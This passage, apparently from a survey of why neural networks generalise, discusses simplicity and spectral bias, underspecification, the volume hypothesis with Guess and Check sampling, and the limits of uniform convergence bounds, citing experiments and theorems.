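For text, the natural version of these statistics is n-gram frequencies, which record how often each sequence of n tokens (words or pieces of words) occurs. If we write each token as a list of 0s with a single 1 marking which token it is, the average list gives the token frequencies, and the average products of entries in neighbouring lists give the frequencies of pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Belrose and colleagues (2024) with this link, and with finding that language models learn low-order token statistics early in training and more complex structure later.

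*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tested the order for n from 1 to 5 in transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in RWKV and Mamba, which do not use standard attention. The models' predictions followed single-token frequencies first and the frequencies of longer sequences later. As larger models moved on to longer sequences, their predictions correlated less with the frequencies of short ones. Even then, the models gave common words too much probability for their context, which reflects the single-token frequencies they learned first.

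These results do not establish a bias towards simplicity as such. *Position* (2026) suggests that training may simply favour patterns that occur often, and that many such patterns in natural data happen to have low order and low frequency.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained small transformers on a mixture of sequences in which the next symbol depended on the previous one and sequences in which it depended on the previous three. The models learned the one-symbol rule even when few training sequences followed it. They took longer to learn the three-symbol rule as the sequences that followed it became rarer, and a model with only 30 embedding dimensions never learned it. These results suggest that training prefers the simpler rule, but frequency could also explain them, because with V symbols a given one-symbol context appears about V² times as often as a given three-symbol one.

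Language models do not always learn short-range statistics first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial language with nested word categories. Early in training, the models treated the broadest categories as uniform and predicted sequences they had never seen, rather than learning the small categories first and merging them later. A rule about broad categories is simple in that it has few parts, but an n-gram count would not reveal it. It is unclear how far this result carries over to natural text.

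### Is the final function simple?

The experiments on frequency, image statistics and n-grams mostly concern the order of learning, and do not show that the final function is simple. Rahaman and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding a wave to the labels of two MNIST classes. When the wave had a high frequency, the network learned the true labels first, so its error on them fell early in training, then rose as it fitted the wave. Learning simple patterns first therefore kept the error low only if training stopped before the network fitted the wave.

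Nearly every random labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe, and a function that fits such labels cannot have a much shorter description. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that fitted random labels, so training does not always find a simple function. The strongest general claim that could hold is that training finds a function not much more complex than it needs to be to fit the data.

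Nakkiran and colleagues found evidence for a weaker claim. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explained stayed level after the early phase, even when training continued to zero training error. They proved a version of this for a linear model. In their setup, each input has one coordinate that matches the label with probability 1 − p, and one other non-zero coordinate, chosen at random from a very large number. SGD fits the mislabelled examples through their random coordinates. New inputs almost never share these coordinates, so the model still labels a fraction 1 − p of them correctly. The final function is a simple rule plus memorised exceptions. The theorem guarantees this only if training starts not too far from the simple rule.

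*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured the frequencies of trained image classifiers. Changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. So a good classifier varies little around the images it has to recognise but may vary a great deal between them, which a single number for the simplicity of the whole function would miss.

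### Networks that ignore useful features

A preference for simple features can cause a network to ignore others that are just as informative. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, so that every image showed a zero and a car in one class, and a one and a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class almost perfectly, and one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

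Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy on the joined images while ignoring the photographs. Shuffling the photographs among the images barely changed the networks' scores, but shuffling the digits made the scores unrelated to the labels.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less predictive than the others. In synthetic data with 50 coordinates, a straight boundary on one coordinate gave 95% accuracy, while each of the others gave 100% but needed a boundary of six linear pieces. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and reached about 95% test accuracy, although their training accuracy was above 98%. They apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple coordinate misclassified, instead of using the other coordinates to classify them correctly.

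A network that used all the features would have a much larger margin. Training's failure to find such a network does not contradict the margin theorems, which describe a limit that training approaches slowly and guarantee only a KKT point. Shah and colleagues proved their own result for a two-layer network after a small, fixed number of steps. In their experiments, neither adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs) nor averaging several networks made the networks use the complex features.

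Later work supports the basic finding but has not settled how common the extreme form is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, noted that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because features are hard to define in natural images. They gave a general definition of the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can widen differences in accuracy between groups if one group is harder for the model to learn, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut. The optimiser also affects when networks come to rely on a shortcut, as this happened at different times under SGD and Muon in the digit-and-pixel task.

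### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A preference for simple features does not always determine which features a network uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores that behave differently under other conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, BiT, 30 times. They then tested all the models on distorted images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

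| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Training runs scored nearly the same on ordinary images, but the differences between their scores were up to 24 times as large on distorted images. A run's score on ordinary images was a weak predictor of how well it would do on distorted ones.

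D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in the language model BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had similar test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90, but relied to very different degrees on associations between gender and occupation as a shortcut. The correlation between the gender that a model associated with an occupation and the actual share of women in it ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

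Shah's networks all learned the same simple feature, while these models differed by chance. This is probably because Shah and colleagues made one feature far simpler than the rest, whereas natural data often contain several that are about equally easy to learn. More recent evidence, such as the stock-volatility forecasts of Cortesi and colleagues, is consistent with the findings of D'Amour and colleagues.

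### Do trained networks forget their initial weights?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the random start's influence survives training. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 from initial weights at 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, with ten seeds per scale. They measured the spread, the difference in mean test accuracy between the best and worst scales. These results are for a nine-layer ResNet with batches of 128.

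| Training procedure | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001, 300 epochs | 26.5 |
| The same, 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, step size 0.001 | 4.0 |
| SGD, step size 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation | 0.0 |

With slow SGD, training accuracy reached at least 99.5% at every initialisation scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Initialisation still affected test accuracy after much longer training. The last row shows a standard training recipe, which had the highest test accuracy, 94.2%.

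The two-weight model helps explain these results. Gradient flow preserves a² − b², which carries the influence of the initial weights, but minibatch noise, weight decay and Adam's rescaling change it at different rates. Das and colleagues estimate the accumulated effect by summing η²/b over the steps for minibatch noise, λη for weight decay of strength λ, and η for Adam, where η is the step size and b is here the batch size. For SGD with step size 0.01 and batches of 128, the spread was 17.4 points when the weight-decay total was 0.94 and less than 1 point when it was 4.7. For slow SGD, the minibatch total was only about 0.012 even after 5,000 epochs, which fits the lack of improvement.

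These formulas come from linear models, and the experiments cover only one family of networks on one dataset. The networks use batch normalisation, which makes a layer's output independent of the overall size of its weights. Larger weights therefore change direction less at each step, so part of the effect of scale may be an effect of step size. Das and colleagues conclude that any preference for simple functions in an untrained network matters less in practice than the regularising effects that build up during training.

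A spread of zero means only that average accuracy no longer depends on the initial scale, and the runs may still compute different functions. The 50 ResNet-50 models of D'Amour and colleagues had nearly equal accuracy but behaved differently on distorted images. Das and colleagues did not test language models, but they cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which the random seed affected the outcome of pretraining.

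## How much comes from the optimiser and how much from the architecture

The choice of optimiser affects which interpolant training reaches, but that does not show that the optimiser causes good generalisation. Most interpolants of a given architecture may generalise well, in which case almost any method would find a good one. To separate the two explanations, researchers compare trained networks with interpolants found at random.

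### The volume hypothesis and Guess and Check

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise fill far more of the space than those that do not. They tested it with Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random, without using gradients, until the network labels every training example correctly. The average test accuracy of networks found this way is the accuracy of a typical interpolant. If gradient descent does better, the improvement comes from the training procedure.

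We can analyse Guess and Check exactly for a single unit with two inputs, each −1 or +1. The unit outputs the sign of b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with b, w₁ and w₂ drawn from the same zero-mean Gaussian. The four possible inputs can be labelled in sixteen ways, and random weights produce some labellings more often than others.

| Function | Number of functions | Share of random weights for each |
|---|---|---|
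| Constant, or depends on one input only | 6 | 10.8% |
| Gives one of the four inputs a different label from the rest (such as AND, OR) | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the two inputs agree (XOR and its opposite) | 2 | 0% |

Suppose the training set contains three of the four inputs, all labelled +1. Two functions fit it, the constant +1 and the one that labels the fourth input −1. Of the weights that fit the data, 71% give the constant. Their prediction for the fourth input is right if the true function is constant and wrong if it is OR. A large volume therefore goes with simple functions, and it helps on new data only if the true function is simple too. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) argues more generally that the volume hypothesis follows from a preference for simple functions and is not a separate explanation.

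Guess and Check works only for tiny training sets. If random networks labelled each example by a coin toss between two classes, about one in 65,000 would fit 16 examples, and about one in four billion would fit 32.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

The bias in the table also appears in networks with hidden layers. Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2019 that the probability of random weights producing a given function varies by many orders of magnitude across functions. Pakman and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that this probability falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer.

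In Bayesian terms, the random initial weights define a prior over functions, and discarding every function that misses a training label gives the posterior. Guess and Check samples from this posterior exactly. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD returns each function about as often as Guess and Check does, in which case the architecture would explain nearly all of SGD's success. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the argument relies on infinitely wide networks.

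Some supporters of the volume hypothesis also doubt the exact Bayesian version. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it is probably false for real networks, partly because SGD does not sample fairly within a single low-loss region. They favour a weaker claim, that training ends in each region with probability proportional to the volume of the basin around it. They estimated that a random draw from the initial distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving like the trained model. This makes Guess and Check infeasible for such a model, but it does not contradict the hypothesis, which concerns relative volumes, because a tiny region can still be far larger than its rivals.

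How simple a function a network with random weights computes depends on its architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures, computed each network's output on a grid of inputs, and measured complexity by frequency, polynomial order and compressibility. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as the weights grew or the network got deeper. Residual connections and layer normalisation lowered complexity, multiplying internal signals together (as attention does) raised it, and width made no difference.

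ReLU and tanh behave differently because scaling up the weights affects their units in different ways. If we multiply a ReLU unit's weights and bias by 10, its output gets ten times larger but its kink stays where it was. The same change turns a tanh unit's smooth curve into an abrupt step, and stacking layers of such units gives a function that jumps often.

Teney and colleagues then built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its output is a sum of waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set the size and position of each wave. With random weights, the output looked like white noise, and Guess and Check no longer found networks that generalised. So Chiang and colleagues' result depends on using an ordinary architecture.

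A preference for simple functions can also hurt generalisation. Teney and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a sum of integers, modulo M, was at most M/2. A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, where the label switches more often, it fitted the training set but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once the researchers tuned how strongly each unit responded to its input.

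### Random search against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, on 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 others. The network was large enough to fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet networks found by Guess and Check had about the same test accuracy as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss, and became more accurate as width increased.

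Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets and more classes, using gradient-free searches that improve the weights step by step. One changes a single weight at a time, and another tries random changes to the best weights so far. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. These searches do not sample interpolants at random, though, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

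Comparing only networks with a similar training loss matters a great deal, because most networks found by Guess and Check have a fairly high loss. Chiang and colleagues note that SGD would do much better without this restriction. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found two confounds.

SGD's advantage over Guess and Check depends on the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is large for such a network. This makes the outputs large too, so once the network labels all the training images correctly, the loss and its gradient are tiny and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did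 not benefit, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predicted classes.

The second confound was how loss was measured. Comparing losses fairly, like comparing margins, requires dividing out the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. For a 100-by-100 identity matrix, this norm is 10 even though the matrix doesn't stretch its input, and the mismatch tends to grow with width. When Peleg and Hein divided by an estimate of the steepest slope of the network's output, the trend reversed, and random networks got worse with width at a fixed loss.

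They therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no such correction. They compared LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on up to 32 images. Widening the networks improved SGD but left both Guess and Check and the chance that a random network fitted the data mostly unchanged. Adding layers made Guess and Check worse and left SGD the same or worse. They attribute the improvement from width to SGD and the decline from depth to the architecture.

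They also started SGD from networks found by Guess and Check, which already fitted every training image. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and the results were similar to those from an ordinary initialisation. This is direct evidence that SGD moves from typical interpolants to better ones, at least on very small training sets.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the conflicting results. Random sampling had done badly with up to 32 training examples, but Yang and colleagues used larger training sets in their 2026 study and found that typical interpolants often generalised as well as highly tuned SGD, or better. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared when the networks were wide enough.

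Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between using networks whose weights are each −1 or +1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. They estimated the counts with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often shows how common that combination is. One estimate took 645 hours. The table gives their results for a network with 75,958 weights on all ten MNIST digits.

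| Training images | Typical interpolant | Full-batch training | Minibatch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The gap to full-batch training shrank from 30 points to 13.5. Repeats of the test used a deeper network, a wider network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Gradient training was still ahead in all 12 combinations of network, dataset and training method, but the gap was smaller at 600 images than at 30. In four of the combinations, the gap grew between 300 and 600 images.

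Whether the advantage of training shrinks as the number of images grows also depends on how we measure it. In the table, the typical interpolant makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. Compared with minibatch training, the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. The gradient-trained networks used Adam and a method for handling binary weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of plain gradient descent.

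Other studies of volume give mixed results. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) found that the most common zero-error networks did very well on a toy dataset of spirals, and better with more layers. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised new, noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task and the trained ones about 75%, so in this experiment the optimiser found more fragile solutions than typical ones.

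In the binary perceptron, a single unit with weights of −1 or +1, the typical interpolant is clearly a poor guide to what training finds. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reviews work showing that typical solutions are isolated from one another, but that training algorithms tend to find rare solutions with many others nearby, which have a much lower test error. Networks of one or two layers with continuous weights show a similar pattern, with a few very wide minima among far more numerous narrow ones.

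### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues proved in 2025 that width and depth can have opposite effects on Guess and Check in matrix factorisation, with or without a nonlinear activation between the layers. As the layers get wider, the test error of Guess and Check rises to chance level, but that of gradient descent does not. As layers are added, Guess and Check comes to generalise perfectly.

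The reason is easiest to see in a two-layer network with no activation and independent Gaussian weights. With k hidden units, each entry of the product of the two weight matrices is a sum of k random terms, divided by √k to keep its size fixed. As k grows, the entries approach independent Gaussians. Guess and Check keeps only the products that match the known entries, but when the entries are independent, the known ones carry no information about the missing ones, so the missing entries are random guesses. Gradient descent from small initial weights avoids this because of its low-rank bias.

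Depth makes the product of random matrices nearly rank one. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. For 2-by-2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger typically halves with each layer, so after ten layers it is around 0.001. In a rank-one matrix, one row and one column determine all the other entries. A deep random product that matches enough known entries must therefore be close to the true matrix if the true matrix has rank one. This argument doesn't apply to true matrices of higher rank.

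By the same calculation, with 50 units per layer it takes about 67 layers to halve the ratio between the two largest singular values. A product of random weight matrices is nearly rank one only when it has many more layers than units per layer. Practical networks are usually wider than they are deep.

These theorems do not transfer directly to ordinary networks. Peleg and Hein found in experiments that width had little effect on Guess and Check and depth made it worse, while Pakman and colleagues found that width helped and depth had mixed effects. Whether size helps seems to depend on the architecture and the task, so it is not safe to assume that bigger networks have better volumes.

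### Why a random interpolant can generalise

Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that random interpolants do well if a much smaller network can produce the labels. Their argument counts weights. Suppose each weight takes one of Q values and that a network with w units in each of D layers computes the true function. Now draw a random network with W units in each layer, where W is much larger than w. It computes the true function if w units in each layer copy the small network and the extra units don't interfere. In each layer, the copy fixes w² weights, and blocking interference fixes another w(W − w), which makes wW in total. The other weights, out of W², can take any value. Leaving out biases and the first and last layers, the share of all weight settings that compute the true function is at least

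p = Q^(−wWD)

Next consider a setting whose true error is above t. The chance that it fits n independent examples is at most (1 − t)^n, which is below e^(−tn). On average, then, interpolants with error above t make up less than e^(−tn) of all settings, while correct copies make up at least p. The chance that Guess and Check returns a bad interpolant is therefore at most e^(−tn)/p. Setting this equal to δ gives

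t = (wWD ln Q + ln(1/δ)) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is below t. Counting every possible setting of the large network would replace wWD with W²D, so the argument improves the bound by a factor of W/w. The small network has to exist, but we don't need to know what it is.

The proof does not work for continuous weights, because the settings that copy the small network exactly have zero volume. In October 2026 Madhow and Wang solved this by letting each copied weight vary within a small interval. The biases of the extra units are so negative that these units stay off, and their outgoing weights can take any value. The construction requires that small changes to the small network's weights barely change its output. In general these changes can grow exponentially with its depth d, which puts a factor of about d into the bound. The result for noiseless labels is

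t = (C₀ wWD ln q + ln(1/δ)) / n, with ln q ≤ (d + 2) ln(16MwD(pX + 2)/τ)

Here the error is the probability that the output misses the true value by more than a tolerance τ ≤ 1. M is the largest allowed weight, p is now the number of inputs, X is their largest size, and C₀ is a constant proportional to the numbers of inputs and outputs. Without C₀ and logarithmic factors, the bound is wdWD/n.

The logarithms matter in practice. The table assumes that a network of width 10 and depth 2, with weights up to 1, can compute the true function, which has one output and 10 inputs between −1 and 1. The tolerance is 0.01 and the large network has five layers. The table also assumes that C₀ is 1, which is probably optimistic.

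| Width W | Weights in the network | Examples needed for a bound of 100% | Examples needed for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41,600 | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 4.0 million | 2.8 million | 28 million |
| 10,000 | 400 million | 28 million | 280 million |

At width 100, the bound is vacuous until there are several times as many examples as weights. At width 10,000, it guarantees an error below 10% with fewer examples than weights, which a bound based on the total number of weights could not do. But that guarantee requires 280 million examples for a function that a network of about 200 weights can express. The bound also grows with W, whereas the test error of trained networks usually falls as they get wider. The bound shows that a random interpolant can generalise in a very large network, but it does not explain why enlarging the network helps.

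A small network only has to approximate the true function. For functions of p inputs with β bounded derivatives, the average error of a random interpolant shrinks at least as fast as n^(−β/(β+2p)), up to logarithmic factors. With two derivatives and ten inputs, halving this bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change up to m of the labels. The interpolant must fit these wrong labels too, but it can still be close to the truth elsewhere. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network at each wrong example, with about m/D spikes per layer. The resulting network is still small and fits all the labels, so the volume argument applies to it. Up to logarithms, the error is then at most of order W(wD + m)d/n. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, this bound is at least about Wε, so for a network of width 100 it is vacuous once 1% of labels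 are wrong. When ε is constant, the result also requires depth proportional to n and holds only for a limited range of n.

### How the two sources of bias combine

The architecture determines how much of the weight space each function fills, and the optimiser determines how far training departs from those proportions. Experiments on small networks give a rough idea of the split. On the digits 0 and 7, guessing gives 50% accuracy, a typical interpolant 82.8% and well-initialised SGD 96.3%, so the architecture alone gave 33 of the 46 points above guessing. For the ten-digit network in the table of Pakman and colleagues, a typical interpolant closed 38% of the gap between guessing and full-batch accuracy with 30 images, and 83% with 600. These shares would change with another task or training method.

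Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly cancel the architecture's preference for simple functions. The network's function is more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, and Adam's rescaling evens out some of this difference. This could explain why Adam often generalises worse than SGD, but it is a conjecture.

Differences in volume do not rule out bad solutions either. Fan and colleagues point out that a minimum twice as wide in each of N directions fills 2^N times the volume, which would make training far more likely to find it. But many narrow minima can outweigh a few wide ones, as in the binary perceptron. Training can also stay near a bad solution. When Liu and colleagues started SGD from weights that had memorised random labels, it stayed nearby and the network generalised poorly.

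Researchers on each side have conceded significant limits to their results. Chiang and colleagues leave large training sets to future work. Teney and colleagues write that their results do not invalidate earlier work on gradient descent, which can reach complex functions that random sampling almost never finds. Madhow and Wang describe uniform sampling as an unrealistic learning rule that is useful for isolating the architecture's contribution. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested a bound based on random networks on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound tracked the effects of architecture, data complexity and training set size well, but they acknowledge that it cannot capture the effects of width or the choice of optimiser.

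Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, and do not claim that extra depth always hurts. They expect that with enough data, deeper networks would also do better under Guess and Check, but sampling takes too much computation to test this. Their narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images, so good weights exist even at that width, but SGD did not find them from a few images. They ask whether a different optimiser could. If so, the advantage of very wide networks would partly reflect the limits of SGD.

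## Why bounds over a whole class of networks fall short

A useful guarantee about test error has to reflect the preference for good interpolants, whether that preference comes from the architecture or the optimiser. The classical uniform convergence bound does not, because it depends only on how rich the hypothesis class is. Later bounds depend on the size of the trained weights rather than their number, or on the length of each trained network's description. The description-length bounds have given the most useful values for large networks.

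### Counting the weights

A fully connected ReLU network with L layers of h units each has about Lh² weights, and its VC dimension is of order L²h², up to logarithmic factors. Putting this into the classical bound gives, for n training examples,

generalisation gap ≤ roughly Lh/√n

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST. With all 60,000 training images, the bound on the error rate is 5 × 1,024/√60,000, or about 2,100%. Lowering it to 100% would take about 26 million images, and lowering it to 10% would take 2.6 billion. The bound also doubles when the width doubles, although wider networks usually have lower test error. It is the same for random labels as for true ones.

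### Measuring the weights

Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound in 2017 that replaces the number of weights with their size. Without constants and logarithmic factors, it is

true error ≤ (share of training examples with score margin below γ) + (BL√h / (γ√n)) × Πₖ ‖Wₖ‖₂ × √( Σₖ ‖Wₖ − Zₖ‖²_F / ‖Wₖ‖²₂ )

Wₖ is the weight matrix of layer k after training, Zₖ is its initial value, and B is the length of the longest input. ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖·‖_F the Frobenius norm. The score margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The product of spectral norms limits how steeply the output can change, so the bound is small if the margins are large relative to this product and the weights end near their initial values. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this is still uniform convergence, because the norms define a class of networks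 and the guarantee covers all of them.

The product makes the bound very sensitive to depth. Suppose the network above has inputs of length 1 and a score margin of 10, and each layer has moved by a distance equal to its spectral norm. The second term is then about 0.15 if every spectral norm is 1, about 4.7 if every one is 2, and about 35 if every one is 3.

Nagarajan and Kolter tested how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained the five-layer network by SGD with a batch size of 1 and a step size of 0.1, stopping each run when 99% of the training images had a score margin of at least 10. Test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bound grew like n^0.68, because the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of spectral norms grew like n. At these rates, 16 times as much data cuts the test error by a factor of 3.3 and raises the bound by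 a factor of 6.6.

The result depends on the training settings, especially the batch size.

| Network | Batch size | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, width 1,024 | 1 | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 |
| Five layers, width 1,024 | 32 | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer, width 50,000 | 1 | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.066) |

The bounds also grew with more data at widths of 128 and 2,000. In the other two settings in the table they fell, but much more slowly than the test error. With 16,384 training images, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that the noisier updates from smaller batches move the weights farther from their initial values without making the network worse.

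They also tried to repair the bound by looking for a better reference point than the initial weights. If two networks trained from the same start on different samples lay close together, their common centre would be a better choice, but the distance between them grew with n at a similar rate. With γ set to the median score margin, the bounds still grew like n^0.48, even though half of the training examples had margins below γ.

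### A linear example where the smallest class fails

Perhaps these norms describe trained networks poorly, and a narrower class would give a better bound. Nagarajan and Kolter considered the narrowest such class, which contains only the functions that the algorithm returns on typical training sets. They constructed a linear problem in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound.

Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, with n the number of training examples. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32 whatever the label. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 that raises the score of every example. The learned weights on the signal part are 2nu, and those on the noise part are the sum of all the training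 examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The signal adds 2nu · 2u = 4 to the score of every example. The noise weights contain each training example's own noise vector, which adds about 32 to that example's score. They have almost nothing in common with the noise of a new example. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the scores are:

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total score |
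|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets all the training examples right and about 0.004% of new examples wrong. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signal and label, the classifier gets them all wrong. The reversed dataset has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary training set, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

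A uniform convergence bound must hold on all training sets except a fraction δ, and the excluded sets must be the same for every classifier. A random training set is excluded with probability at most δ, and so is its reversed copy. If δ is at most ¼, the bound therefore holds on both with probability at least ½. The classifier trained on the original set also nearly always has a true error of at most a tiny ε and misclassifies every point in the reversed set. So there is at least one training set for which all of this is true. Its classifier belongs to the class, so the bound must cover that classifier on the reversed set, where its error is 100%. The bound must then be at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires D to be larger than n by a logarithmic factor.

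Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They trained on n points, with n between 4,000 and 65,000, and test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new dataset was also typical of the distribution, but the network misclassified all of it. Its decision boundary bent around each training point just far enough to misclassify the nearest point on the other sphere. They conjecture that SGD on overparameterised networks generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities near the training data.

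### How far the theorem reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that there are learning problems in which gradient descent generalises well but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous, even if it covers only the classifiers that training returns. A two-sided bound limits how far training error can be from true error in either direction. They proved this result for a linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights. Their argument for a ReLU network relies on an experimental observation for its crucial step. They did not prove that uniform convergence fails for image classifiers in practice, for every overparameterised network, or for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

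Later summaries often drop some of these conditions. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that common spectral-norm bounds grow with the size of the training set, but don't mention that the bounds fell with it at a batch size of 32. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, first describe the theorem as ruling out tight algorithm-dependent bounds in the overparameterised setting, then add that it concerns uniform convergence and a linear classifier. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, claims only that the failure occurs "in some example overparameterized settings".

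The failure is also in the harmless direction, because the reversed dataset makes a good classifier look bad. A guarantee for users only has to rule out a bad classifier that looks good. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result would not apply to such a one-sided bound, but that existing proof techniques are hard to make one-sided. In the linear example, a one-sided bound over the returned classifiers is trivially true because they all have a tiny true error, but proving it this way requires already knowing the true error.

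### Replies that keep uniform convergence

One reply restricts the guarantee to functions that fit the training data. The classifier in the linear example does not fit the reversed dataset, so a guarantee about interpolants of that dataset does not cover it. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved such a guarantee for linear regression with Gaussian inputs in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. Applied to interpolants with a small Euclidean norm, it recovers the benign overfitting result of Bartlett and colleagues for the minimum-norm fit. It also gives a new result for the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues claim that norm-based bounds can explain benign overfitting "at least in some settings".

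Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a simpler predictor Q that stays close to the trained predictor h. The average generalisation gap of h splits into three parts:

gap of h = (true error of h − true error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (training error of Q − training error of h)

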